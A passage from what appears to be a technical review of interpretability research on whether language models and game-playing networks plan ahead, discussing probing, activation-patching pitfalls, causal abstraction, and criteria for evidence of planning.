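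The mechanism is clear, but the sample is small, with five pairs of first lines and 20 completions for each. The test also measures only the final rhyme. Gemma may store only the sound "-ear" at the line break and select "appear" when it reaches the end of the line. To show that Gemma selects the word early and builds the line towards it, as Claude seems to, Ma and Rui would have to test whether the patch also changes the middle of the line to fit the new ending.

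### Information left behind for later words

A network can contain information about later words without having computed it for that purpose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways such information could arise. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something now that is useful only later. With *breadcrumbs*, the features that help with the present word happen to help with later ones too.

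Ordinary training encourages both. If ℓⱼ is the error in predicting the word at position j, and θᵢ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i, training adjusts the weights according to the sum

∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i improve the current prediction, while those with j > i train the network to compute something at position i that reduces a later error. Wu and colleagues trained *myopic* networks by deleting the j > i terms. A myopic network can still use the results of its earlier computations, but it isn't trained to prepare anything for later positions. The difference in performance between an ordinary network and a myopic one therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

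The first experiment used an artificial task in which preparation should help. At each position the network receives a number x. Usually it only has to repeat x, but sometimes it has to add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard, so it helps to compute each one in advance, in case it is needed. When the sum was required 30 per cent of the time, the ordinary network's error was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, while always answering zero would give an error of 1.26. Probes confirmed that the ordinary network was computing the sines ahead of time.

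On natural text, the difference was small. An ordinary GPT-2 network had an error of 3.28, and a myopic one, which was not trained to prepare for later words, had an error of 3.40. A network that could not use earlier activations at all had an error of 5.33, so most of the benefit of context did not depend on that training. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest that Wu and colleagues tested, which had 2.8 billion weights.

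In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a larger gap in tiny networks trained on children's stories, with errors of 2.53 and 3.29. The value of preparation evidently depends on the text as well as the size of the network. But their analysis of Gemma 2, a much larger model, supports the breadcrumbs explanation. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effects on the next word and on later words. Features that mainly affect later words, which are likely cases of pre-caching, were less useful than other features for predicting words up to five positions ahead.

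The features with the most delayed effects often related to code or the formal structure of a text, and strengthening them made the model write more code and punctuation. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that networks that generated strings from a grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens, while networks that had to find a path through a graph held information about tokens much further ahead.

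The breadcrumbs explanation weakens any claim that rests on decoding future words. It weakens the evidence from edits less, because whether future information is a breadcrumb or pre-cached doesn't determine whether the model is planning. The feature for "accountant" helps the model choose the very next word, "an", and then helps it write "accountant". By Wu and colleagues' definition that is a breadcrumb, and a myopic network could learn it, yet it passes both parts of Hanna and Ameisen's test. The rhyme in the largest Gemma model is of little use in choosing the first word of the next line, so it looks like pre-caching, but nobody has shown that it shapes the line.

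A small gap on ordinary text is also compatible with planning in a few places. The error is an average over all words, and line breaks in rhyming verse are rare, so a model could plan at each of them without changing the average much.

### Planning a line of code

Planning is more useful in code, since an early choice can commit a model to a whole approach. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) looked for planned words in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. It used 60 short Python problems that the version trained to follow instructions could solve.

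They say that the model plans if one of its features promotes a word that appears later in the output, and if suppressing that feature changes the next word, changes at least one word in between and removes the later word. If suppressing it has an effect only immediately before the later word, they say that the model improvises.

One problem asked for a list of pairs sorted by the second item in each. The model's solution contained `key=lambda x: x[1]`, where 1 stands for the second item because Python counts from zero. A feature that promotes "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces this expression. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead, without specifying what to sort by. In another problem, the model had to compute a tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Suppressing a feature for "2" before the opening bracket made the model try a step-by-step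 calculation instead of the formula, and the calculation failed.

By these criteria, the model planned in 13 of the 60 problems and improvised in 11, while 36 remained unclassified. In some problems, the later word already appeared in the prompt, so its feature might have reflected only the prompt and not a plan. In others, the edit made the model write nonsense, which could happen whether or not it had a plan.

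The second condition is weaker than backward planning because any change to the words in between satisfies it, whether or not they fit the later word. The examples also allow a simpler explanation: the feature for "2" may represent something else that the solution depends on. It first became active in the network's first layer, on the word "find" in the problem description, where the network can hardly have worked out a formula. Nainani and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their features promote one relevant word among several unrelated ones. Equally strong edits to unrelated features would be a useful comparison.

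The version of the model without instruction training solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It may plan less well, or the planned problems may be harder. One failure does suggest a faulty plan. On the tetrahedral number problem, this version had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula containing the minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature, it wrote the correct formula.

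Nainani and colleagues also gave the carrot couplet to the instruction-trained model, which ended it with "a crunchy habit". No feature met both conditions. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, where the sound of "grab it" and the idea of compulsion in "had to" combined to produce the word. A model can therefore rhyme well without planning. The failure of a small model is weak evidence about the largest current ones, since the ability seems to grow with scale.

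### Events in a story

Stories allow researchers to test for planning further ahead than couplets or single functions do. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion weights write 500 stories each. Another language model marked the main events and labelled each by what it changed: a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world. The researchers then tested whether probes could predict the labels of upcoming events from the activations at the end of the current one.

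In all four models, the probes beat guesses based on how common each label was for at least four events ahead. But a story's text also gives clues about what will happen next. The researchers therefore trained other predictors on a separate model's numerical summaries of the same text, and the probes clearly beat these only for the next event. Their success with later events is therefore weak evidence that the models had decided anything.

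The researchers also tried to change the events by taking the direction that predicted a change in a relationship and adding it to the activations at every step of the story. In OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, strong edits made such events more common and subtracting the direction made them rarer, but the edits made the writing somewhat worse. The same method had no comparable effect in a Gemma model, even though coming events were easiest to decode from that model. The successful edits do not show that OLMo had planned those events, because adding the direction at every step can shift a story towards relationships without changing any decision the model had already made.

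### A target without an environment

Of the behaviours tested in these experiments, Claude's couplet writing comes closest to planning, but it does not require a model of an environment. To write towards "rabbit", a network needs information about how words sound and which phrases can lead up to them, but it need not represent a world state or predict how an action would change it. Claude had two possible endings active at once, which resembles search, but it could have favoured "rabbit" simply because the first line mentions a carrot. The experiments do not show that it computed what each ending would require and compared the results.

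Programs do have an environment, so they could support a more direct test. If a Karel robot faces east with its goal straight ahead, the network would normally write `move`. If researchers changed the encoded direction to north, a network that uses the robot's state should write `turnRight` first. But a reflex could also produce that turn, as with the door at the junction. A stronger test would edit the encoded state to include an obstacle further along the path, then check whether the network chooses a different route before the robot reaches the obstacle.

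## How edits to a network can mislead

A successful edit, like a failed one, has several possible explanations. Suppose researchers change an agent's encoding of a door from "open" to "shut", and the agent then turns right. The agent may have used that encoding to choose its turn, but the edit may also have caused the turn through a mechanism that plays no part in the agent's normal behaviour.

### Activations outside their normal range

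Suppose an activation h is 0 when a door is open and 1 when it is shut. A unit in the next layer computes max(0, h − 3) and pushes the agent to the right. Since h never exceeds 1 on real inputs, the unit stays at 0 and the agent ignores the door. If researchers add 5 to h while the door is open, to make sure the edit has an effect, the unit rises to 2 and the agent turns right, which a real shut door would never make it do.

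*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common kinds of edit push activations outside the range that real inputs produce. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate hidden pathways like the unit above. The paper reduces the problem in simple settings by training edits to stay closer to natural activations, but it offers no general method for identifying the harmful cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that measuring how far an edit moves activations from their natural range is not enough, because the measure responds to both harmless and harmful changes. Nobody knows which edits to a real network succeed for the right reason, so a better method could not be tested against known cases.

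A useful control is to start with values that occur on real inputs and increase the strength gradually. In the example, setting h to 1 does nothing, so researchers should be suspicious of the effect at 5. But an edit that creates an unnatural state is not necessarily misleading, since Othello-GPT predicted the right moves even for boards that no game can reach.

### Activating a dormant pathway

Using values from real runs does not remove the risk, because combining parts of two runs can create a state that occurred in neither. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with two activations. In a version of the example with a door, the first activation is 1 when the door is open and −1 when it is shut, but it is *disconnected*, meaning that it has no effect on the output. The second would make the agent turn right if it fell below −0.5, but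 it is *dormant*, meaning that it is 0 on all real inputs. The agent therefore always goes left.

Researchers now patch a run with a shut door into a run with an open one, but only along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. If h is the pair of activations in the run they edit and h* the pair in the other run, the result is

h′ = h + [(h* − h) · v] v

With h = (1, 0) and h* = (−1, 0), the term in square brackets is −√2, so h′ = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1). The second activation falls from 0 to −1, and the agent turns right.

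| Part replaced | Activations afterwards | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | left |
| First activation | (−1, 0) | left |
| Second activation | (1, 0) | left |
| Both activations | (−1, 0) | left |
| Diagonal only | (0, −1) | right |

The first activation makes the diagonal differ between the two runs, and the second makes it affect the output. Neither activation alone links the door to the turn.

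Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that mention two people, repeat one name and should end with the other. Earlier work had found that the model uses the order of the names, and that one component in layer 8 contributes little to this. The researchers trained a direction in that component so that editing along it would make the model behave as if the names had swapped places. For comparison, they trained another direction in the main activations, which pass from layer to layer. The table shows the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log odds, that each edit removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

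| Part replaced | Layer-8 component | Main activations |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| All activations there | −8 | 123.6 |

In the main activations, all three edits have similar effects. In the component, the edit loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and replacing all the activations slightly strengthens the correct answer. When random weights replaced the component's own, training found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the result seems to depend on where the component sits in the network and not on anything it has learned.

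### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, consider such effects real discoveries about a network's geometry. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test. Their example is a small network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three activations (x, 0, x). It outputs twice the second activation plus the third, so the output is x, and the third activation seems to carry it.

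Patching a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives activations (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. This edit is misleading because it combines a disconnected activation with a dormant one. Patching only the third activation, along (0, 0, 1), also gives 5. But when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1), the remaining direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gave an output of only 1.8, so (0, 0, 1) failed the test even though everyone considered it the correct direction.

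The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, which gives an output of 5, so the correct direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because what remains of both lies along (0, 2, 1), the only direction that affects this network's output. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction between the two directions is artificial in this network, because rotating the axes swaps their roles. For GPT-2, they assume that components are meaningful units and rely on the other two checks.

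Wu and colleagues also object that the edit to the layer-8 component changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. A change in log odds can look large without affecting behaviour. For example, if the probability of the preferred answer falls from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent, the model loses half of its preference in log odds. But GPT-2's preference was much stronger, about 33 to 1 on average. The edit removed 46.7 per cent of it in log odds, leaving about 6 to 1, which is a substantial change for one component among several that carry the signal.

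Wu and colleagues are right that the edit reveals something real about the network. But Makelov and colleagues' worry matters more for whether a network causally uses an encoded fact, because a pathway that is dormant on real inputs cannot explain ordinary behaviour. Replacing the whole component is the more useful check, although it could miss two parts that normally cancel each other out. The Othello edits are less exposed to the problem because they changed the main activations, where Makelov and colleagues think the illusion is less likely.

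### Writing the action instead of the state

The directions in GPT-2 came from distributed alignment search, a method that adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the output the researchers want. If the training examples are too narrow, the direction may just encode the answer. Wu and colleagues raise this objection to another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such an edit could succeed trivially, by returning whatever answer belonged to the other input.

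In the same way, an edit meant to shut a door may insert the action "turn right" without changing how the network encodes the door. Researchers can check this by testing the edit where a shut door requires a different action, such as going left. If the edit inserted the action, the agent will still turn right.

Much of a learned direction's effect may come from its training, even when the direction works on new examples. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied a language model that completes a film review with "great" or "terrible". Replacing all the activations just before the output changed the model's preference between the two words exactly as much as switching the review did, because the output depends only on those activations. Replacing only their component along one learned direction changed the preference three times as much.

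Editing one learned direction in a network's activations can have a larger effect than replacing all the activations if the rest of the replacement has the opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole has an effect of 1 and the learned direction has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2. Training that rewards an ever larger effect favors such a direction. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of switching the review, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing every learned edit with a replacement of all the activations at the same place, which requires no training.

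Most of the board and maze studies trained their probes to read the state, so the training did not favor directions with a large effect on the output. Such a probe can still pick up an action that usually accompanies the state. If an agent nearly always turns right at shut doors, the probe's direction for "shut" may partly encode "turn right". Training the probe on situations where the same state leads to different actions fixes this.

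### A mapping that makes any network fit

Researchers sometimes claim that a network implements a whole algorithm, such as one that calculates the reward on each branch and picks the branch with the larger reward. To test this, they map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then copy a variable's value from one run into another, in both the network and the algorithm, and check that the outputs agree. If the outputs always agree, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

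Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the mapping can be any reversible function. Every algorithm for a task then fits every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
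- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions explain the result. Since the activations identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can itself compute the algorithm's answer and then select activations that make the network give that answer. A network that acts from habit could therefore count as a planner if it met the conditions.

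The problem also arises in practice, even when the last condition is not met. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on a name task like the one above. With a flexible mapping, an algorithm for the task perfectly fitted models with random weights, although such models cannot do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions is therefore a sensible first remedy, but it assumes that the network encodes the variables linearly. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Researchers could instead report how the fit improves as the mapping becomes more complex, though nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow. Testing the mapping on new inputs is more promising. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mapping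 failed when they tested it on names that were not used in training.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under loose enough definitions, it is trivial to claim that a physical system runs a program. They accept that a network may implement an algorithm in this minimal sense, but think the algorithm explains little unless it predicts new behaviour. For example, a child who has learned a general method for telling whether two pairs of shapes show the same relation, "same" or "different", should also manage pairs of arrows. By this standard, a mapping from a maze network to a planner should predict routes in mazes that the researchers did not use to fit the mapping.

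### When reading and control come apart

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer trained to count up to ten black shapes. The network divides an image into patches, gives each its own list of activations, and collects information for its answer in an extra list, the CLS token. The researchers ran the network on an image with two shapes and on a copy with one shape removed, then replaced activations from one run with those from the other.

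The strangest result came from the shape that appears in both images. When the researchers patched its middle-layer activations from the two-shape run into the one-shape run, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2. If these activations had represented only that shape, the answer should not have changed. They must also have carried information about the rest of the image, although linear probes could not read the count from them accurately. In the final layers, probes read the count from the shapes' activations with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching them no longer changed the answer. Probes could read the count from the CLS token with about 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

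This is partly because the network takes its answer from the CLS token, so information that reaches the other activations very late has little or no time to affect the output. The contrast in the middle layers is also less sharp than it looks, because the probes had to identify one count out of ten, while patching only had to shift the answer between two. The patched information was imprecise, since in an image with three shapes, transplanting one shape's activations raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang report the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use a piece of information.

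People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in shares they have not sold, than after one that is final. In the second study, *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google. They subtracted the average activations for open outcomes from those for final ones at layer 18. The resulting direction correctly ranked 91.1 per cent of new prompt pairs.

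They then added the direction while the model chose a bet of between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs when they pushed towards "final", but it also rose by about 12 francs when they pushed towards "open". If the edit had changed the intended fact, pushing in opposite directions should have moved the bet in opposite directions, so the small increases probably had another cause.

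Walsh and Barkett conclude that the direction in Gemma from which one can read whether an outcome is open or final does not reliably control its choices. This is weak evidence that Gemma ignores the distinction, because the edits may not have changed how Gemma represents it. When Walsh and Barkett separately asked Gemma to classify each outcome as open or final, a strong edit towards "final" raised the share of "final" answers only from 14.0 to 19.8 per cent, and an edit the other way lowered it to 12.0 per cent. The edits also covered only one layer and the last token.

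### Controls for a careful study

Suppose researchers want to show that an agent uses the encoded state of a door in a maze. They should choose the direction and strength of the edit on one set of mazes, test the edit on another set, and include four controls.

- *Random directions of equal size.* The researchers need many of them, since the Sokoban results varied widely from one random vector to the next. Even then the comparison is lenient, because a random direction may barely touch anything the network uses.
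- *Edits to irrelevant facts.* The researchers could shut a door that lies on no useful route, or change the encoded colour of a wall. The agent should carry on as before. An edit that secretly writes "turn right" is likely to fail this control, because it will turn the agent even where the door does not matter.
- *A prediction of the exact new behaviour, made in advance.* "The agent will change course" is too easy to satisfy. A full route is much harder to match by luck: with three exits at each of four junctions, a random choice would succeed once in 81 attempts. The predicted route should also differ between mazes, so that no single action can account for all the successes.
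- *A check on other decoded facts.* After the edit, probes in later layers should still find the agent, the goal and the other walls where they were. Facts that depend on the door, such as the length of the shortest route, should change to match. The probe that supplied the edit cannot serve as this check, since it will read "shut" simply because the researchers wrote that into the activations.

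## What evidence should count as planning

Good controls can show that an edit changed a network's behaviour by changing the intended fact in its world model. They do not show how the network uses that fact, which could trigger a reflex as well as inform a plan. Psychologists faced the same problem when studying rats in the first half of the twentieth century, and the tests they devised carry over well to networks.

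### Tests from animal learning

Most psychologists of Edward Tolman's time explained a rat's progress through a maze as a growing set of links between stimuli and responses, but Tolman argued that rats learned a map. Both theories predict much the same behaviour while the maze stays the same, so the useful experiments change something after training. In one kind, researchers let a rat explore a maze without food and add the food later. Dolan and Dayan (2013) report in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* that such rats learned the way to the food faster than rats new to the maze. The rats that had explored the maze had evidently learned something about its layout when there was no reward to strengthen any response.

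Dolan and Dayan give two criteria for goal-directed action. The animal must know what its action leads to, and it must want that result when it chooses. Outcome devaluation tests whether the action depends on what the animal currently wants. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unpalatable, and then let the rat press the lever again. They withhold the food during this test so that the rat can't learn from it that pressing now produces food it dislikes. A goal-directed rat presses less, while a rat acting from habit keeps pressing. Researchers test whether the rat knows what pressing leads to by making the food equally available whether or not it presses. A goal-directed rat should again press less.

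In one experiment, people with brief training on a task stopped working for a food they no longer wanted, while people with long training on the same task kept working for it. Good performance on a familiar task is therefore weak evidence of how the subject chooses.

Tolman's detour problem changes the route instead of the reward. Experimenters block a path that the animal has learned and test whether it immediately takes the best remaining one. A related experiment from 1946 became the most famous evidence for cognitive maps. Rats first learned a winding path to food. The experimenters then blocked that path and opened 18 new ones that fanned out in front of the rats. Of the 53 rats, 19 chose the path that led close to where the food had been.

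That result has not held up well. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments of this type and found that subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of them. Taking the shortcut also has simpler explanations, such as adding up one's own movements to get the direction of the food. Failure to take it is just as hard to interpret, because in one study, groups of people who rarely took the shortcut could point to the goal as well as the group that took it most often.

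Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by changing a single fact inside the network. They usually keep the weights fixed, so the network cannot learn about the change from experience, and they have to introduce it through the input or an edit. Moving the encoded cheese in the maze agent is like changing the reward, while adding a connection to a maze transformer's map is like opening a new path. These two edits test different abilities, as a simple reinforcement learning algorithm shows.

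### Predicting the future without planning

The algorithm relies on the successor representation, a table of stored predictions about which states follow which. For each pair of states s and s′, it records

M(s, s′) = E[∑ₜ γᵗ I(sₜ = s′)], starting from s₀ = s

Here I is 1 if the agent is in s′ at time t and 0 otherwise, E is the average over what may happen, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later visits count for less. M(s, s′) is therefore the expected number of future visits to s′, with discounting. If R(s′) is the reward in s′, the value of being in s is

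V(s) = ∑ M(s, s′) R(s′)

with the sum taken over all states s′.

Suppose a junction has two one-way passages. The left passage runs through squares L1 and L2 to room A, which holds a reward of 10. The right passage runs through R1 and R2 to room B, which holds 6. With γ = 0.9, room A is two steps from L1, so M(L1, A) = 0.9² = 0.81 and V(L1) = 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. In the same way, V(R1) = 0.81 × 6 = 4.86. The agent compares these values and goes left.

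Now the researchers raise the reward in B to 20 and put the agent directly into B, where it discovers the change. The agent updates R(B), multiplies again and gets V(R1) = 16.2. At the junction it goes right, although it has never walked from there to the larger reward.

In a separate test, the rewards stay at 10 and 6, but a wall separates L2 from A. The researchers put the agent on L2 until it learns that L2 no longer leads to A. This changes M(L2, A) to 0 but leaves M(L1, A) at 0.81, because the agent updates the predictions for a square only when it moves on from that square. At the junction, it still calculates a value of 8.1 for the left passage and walks into the dead end. The table compares this agent with one that stores only the values and one that stores single steps and works out the rest when it has to choose.

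| Change after training | Stored values | Successor representation | Model of single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | left | left | left |
| Reward in B rises to 20 | left | right | right |
| Wall between L2 and A | left | left | right |

The agent may correct its mistake after walking into the dead end once, whereas a planner would not need to walk into it. If the agent moves its old prediction halfway towards the new evidence, M(L1, A) falls to 0.405 and V(L1) falls to 4.05, which is less than 4.86.

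In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated such agents in grid versions of Tolman's tasks. Agents using the successor representation found the shortest path to a new reward immediately but failed the detour task. The researchers tried a wide range of settings, and none made a failing algorithm pass. Bad settings could make a capable algorithm fail, so in these tests success is more informative than failure.

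This example shows that an agent can represent future states and use them to make choices without having a plan, so finding such representations in a network's activations is not enough to show that it plans. A probe could decode "A comes later" from this agent, and an edit to M(L1, A) would change its choice. But M gives only the time the agent can expect to spend in A, not which actions lead there or what happens if one of them fails.

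Edits to a goal have the same weakness. The maze agent saw a new maze each time, so it could not have relied on predictions stored for one layout and must have computed something from the picture. But changing the encoded location of the cheese tests only how the agent combines the result of that computation with a goal. Editing an encoded wall or connection some distance from the choice better tests how the agent computed that result.

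An agent can pass even the detour test without planning at the junction if it replays old experiences between trials and corrects its stored predictions before the test begins. A weaker response to changed transitions than to changed rewards also doesn't prove that a learner stores predictions. People adjust to both kinds of change, but more readily to new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulated a learner that has a full model but learns about rewards three times as fast as about transitions, which could also explain this difference. Similarly, editing a connection in a network may have less effect than editing a goal just because the edit is weaker.

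### Eight steps towards a claim of planning

A claim that a network plans combines several smaller claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

A probe must decode the state of the world more accurately from the network than from suitable controls, such as an untrained network. This makes it unlikely that the probe computed the state itself, but doesn't show that the network uses the state. If editing the encoded state then changes the behaviour as predicted, the network does use it. A reflex that maps the current state to an action would respond to the edit in the same way, so this result doesn't distinguish planning from reflex.

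To rule out a simple reflex, the effect should also hold over several moves and for combinations of facts that never occurred in training. An edit that actually just writes one action into the activations will rarely produce a whole correct route. A network that adds up separate rules, like the one that counts obstacles at the junction, may still pass this test, and so may a network that recalculates at every square and never represents more than its next move.

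Further evidence is that the activations encode future actions or states separately from the present state. A probe for the future has to beat the best prediction from the present state alone, since in many tasks the present largely determines what comes next. A probe that does this shows that the network isn't only reacting to the present state, but the probe could still be reading stored predictions like those in M, or a record of a choice the network has already made.

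If a network plans, changing a predicted consequence should change its choice. To test this, researchers can leave the present state and the encoded actions unchanged and edit only what the actions lead to, for example from "the left passage ends in A" to "the left passage ends at a wall". If the agent then turns right instead of left, it is not just following a stored route. Improving the predicted outcome of a route the agent had rejected should likewise make the agent take it. A successor representation can respond to new rewards without planning, so the edit should change a transition several steps away.

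An agent can abandon a blocked route without considering any other, but to abandon an inferior one, it normally needs an alternative to compare it with. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), which breaks the Sokoban study down into separate claims, treats these cases as one, describing the agent as revising a plan when its route is "infeasible or inferior".

A component that responds to the difference between two predicted outcomes before the final output would be evidence that the network compares alternatives. This evidence would rule out look-ahead along a single sequence of actions, as well as several separate look-aheads whose scores are combined only when the network converts them into probabilities. It would not show how the network finds its alternatives or how many it considers.

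Tracing the mechanism means showing which parts of the network carry out which steps. Geiger and colleagues express the requirement as an equation. Let N be the network, A the algorithm it supposedly implements, i an edit to the network and ω(i) the corresponding edit to the algorithm. If τ translates the state of the network into the variables of the algorithm, then

τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(A, ω(i))

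for every edit i that has a counterpart. In words, editing the network and translating the result gives the same answer as editing the algorithm and running it. The algorithm may leave things out. In one of their examples, a network of 13 units implements a circuit that checks whether two pairs of inputs agree with each other, and four of the units correspond to nothing in the circuit. A traced mechanism excludes other algorithms that would respond in the same way to the few edits researchers happened to try. As Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows, it does so only if the translation is simple and also works on new inputs.

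Finally, researchers should measure how much of the network's ordinary behaviour the mechanism explains. A network may plan in a few chosen puzzles and act from habit everywhere else, or form a good plan and then override it, as Leela does in the forgotten puzzles. Measuring this keeps researchers from attributing most of the network's behaviour to a rare mechanism, but the result applies only to situations like those in the sample.

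### How the cases compare

In the table, "shown" means the evidence is good, "partly" means it is narrow, mixed or open to a simpler explanation, "failed" means researchers tested the step without success, and a dash means they did not test it. The maze column covers the transformers that read mazes as text, and the taxi column covers the network trained on random walks.

| Step | Othello | Chess | Sokoban, box routes | Mazes | Taxi | Grid world | Karel | Claude's verse |
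|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State decodable beyond controls | shown | – | – | shown | shown | partly | partly | – |
| Editing the state works as predicted | shown | – | – | partly | shown | failed | – | – |
| New combinations, several steps | partly | partly | shown | partly | partly | – | – | shown |
| Future represented separately | – | shown | shown | – | – | partly | partly | shown |
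| Changed consequence changes choice | – | partly | shown | partly | – | – | – | – |
| Alternatives compared | – | partly | partly | – | – | – | – | partly |
| Mechanism traced | partly | partly | shown | partly | partly | – | – | partly |
| Share of behaviour measured | partly | partly | partly | – | – | – | – | partly |

Not every case has to start at the first step. Leela's network and the Sokoban agent receive the board as input, so researchers had little reason to decode it, and Claude's couplets involve no world state. A total score across the steps would also be misleading, because Othello-GPT would gain points for representing the board without coming any closer to planning.

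The evidence for planning is much stronger for the Sokoban agent than for the other networks, and only the Sokoban agent has good evidence that a predicted consequence affects the choice. The evidence that it compares alternatives is weaker, because directions compete on a square, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no separate values for rival plans. The maze transformers are the most promising case for further work, since editing their map can already change the route.

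*Agentic Large Language Models* gives Claude more credit, attributing to it a limited form of trying out alternatives before acting, an idea from the psychologist Kenneth Craik. Claude did have two endings active at once, but having alternatives active is only part of trying them out.

The rows on consequences and alternatives, which matter most for telling planning from look-ahead, have the most dashes, so the table reflects which experiments researchers have run more than what networks cannot do. The only outright failure is also uncertain, because an edit can miss its target. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), six standard methods, including activation patching, never changed the rhyme at the end of a line written by Gemma 2 2B. One of them could change "Paris" to "Berlin" in a factual sentence with a probability of 39.3 per cent, so the method itself was working.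 An approach based on sparse features then changed the rhymes. If the researchers had stopped after the first six methods, the table would have listed the model as "failed".

### Must a network use what it represents?

Some of the disagreement about these cases comes from the word "representation". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review what neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers mean by it, and distinguish three levels. At the lowest, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. At the next, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or stored in a format the system could use. At the highest, the system must actually use it. The seven authors do not agree on a single definition, and they say the higher levels are not necessarily more correct.

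At the lowest level, probing is sufficient. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something just means carrying information about it, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But many other things would then count as representations too. Baker and colleagues note that, on this view, a person's heart rate represents excitement.

There are reasons to ask only that information be in a format the network could use, without also requiring evidence that the network uses it. Whether a system uses some information depends on the task. A rat running to food in a maze has no use for the texture of the walls, but the texture helps if the rat decides to climb out. So when an edit has no effect in a single experiment, the experiment may just have set the wrong task. Information can also help with later learning without affecting present behaviour,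 as when engineers train a network further on a new task that draws on information it previously did not use. The usual test of format is whether a linear probe can read the information, which assumes that later parts of the system can do roughly what the probe does. As Baker and colleagues say, this gives an account of how a system could possibly work.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three more demanding criteria: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Millière and Buckner took their criteria from this paper. Harding presents them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

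To test for use, researchers need an edit that removes the information without knowing exactly how the network reads it. Harding's solution is to require the edit to work against every plausible reader. If h is the list of activations, a(h) the edited list and g a probe, then

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every successful probe g that could plausibly resemble the way the rest of the network reads the information. H is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the probe's answer is. If the edit makes all these probes less certain, leaves everything else unchanged and makes the network worse at its task, the network was using the information. No experiment meets this standard exactly, since nobody can list every plausible probe, but it explains why removing a single probe's direction proves so little.

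Millière and Buckner add that merely disturbing the network should not be enough to explain its behaviour after an edit. Others reject the misrepresentation criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation need not include it, because representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the criterion redundant for its own purposes, because the paper already requires beliefs to be accurate and the model to use them.

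For claims about planning, the stricter side, which requires that the network use the information, has the better argument. Such claims are about how a network chooses, so information that does not affect the choice cannot be part of the explanation. Information in a usable format is enough for other purposes, such as reading a network's map from outside. The possibility of misrepresentation is very useful in experiments, though it may not belong in a definition. If a network acts on false information planted in its activations, the content of those activations matters, whereas ablation would show only that the activations matter.

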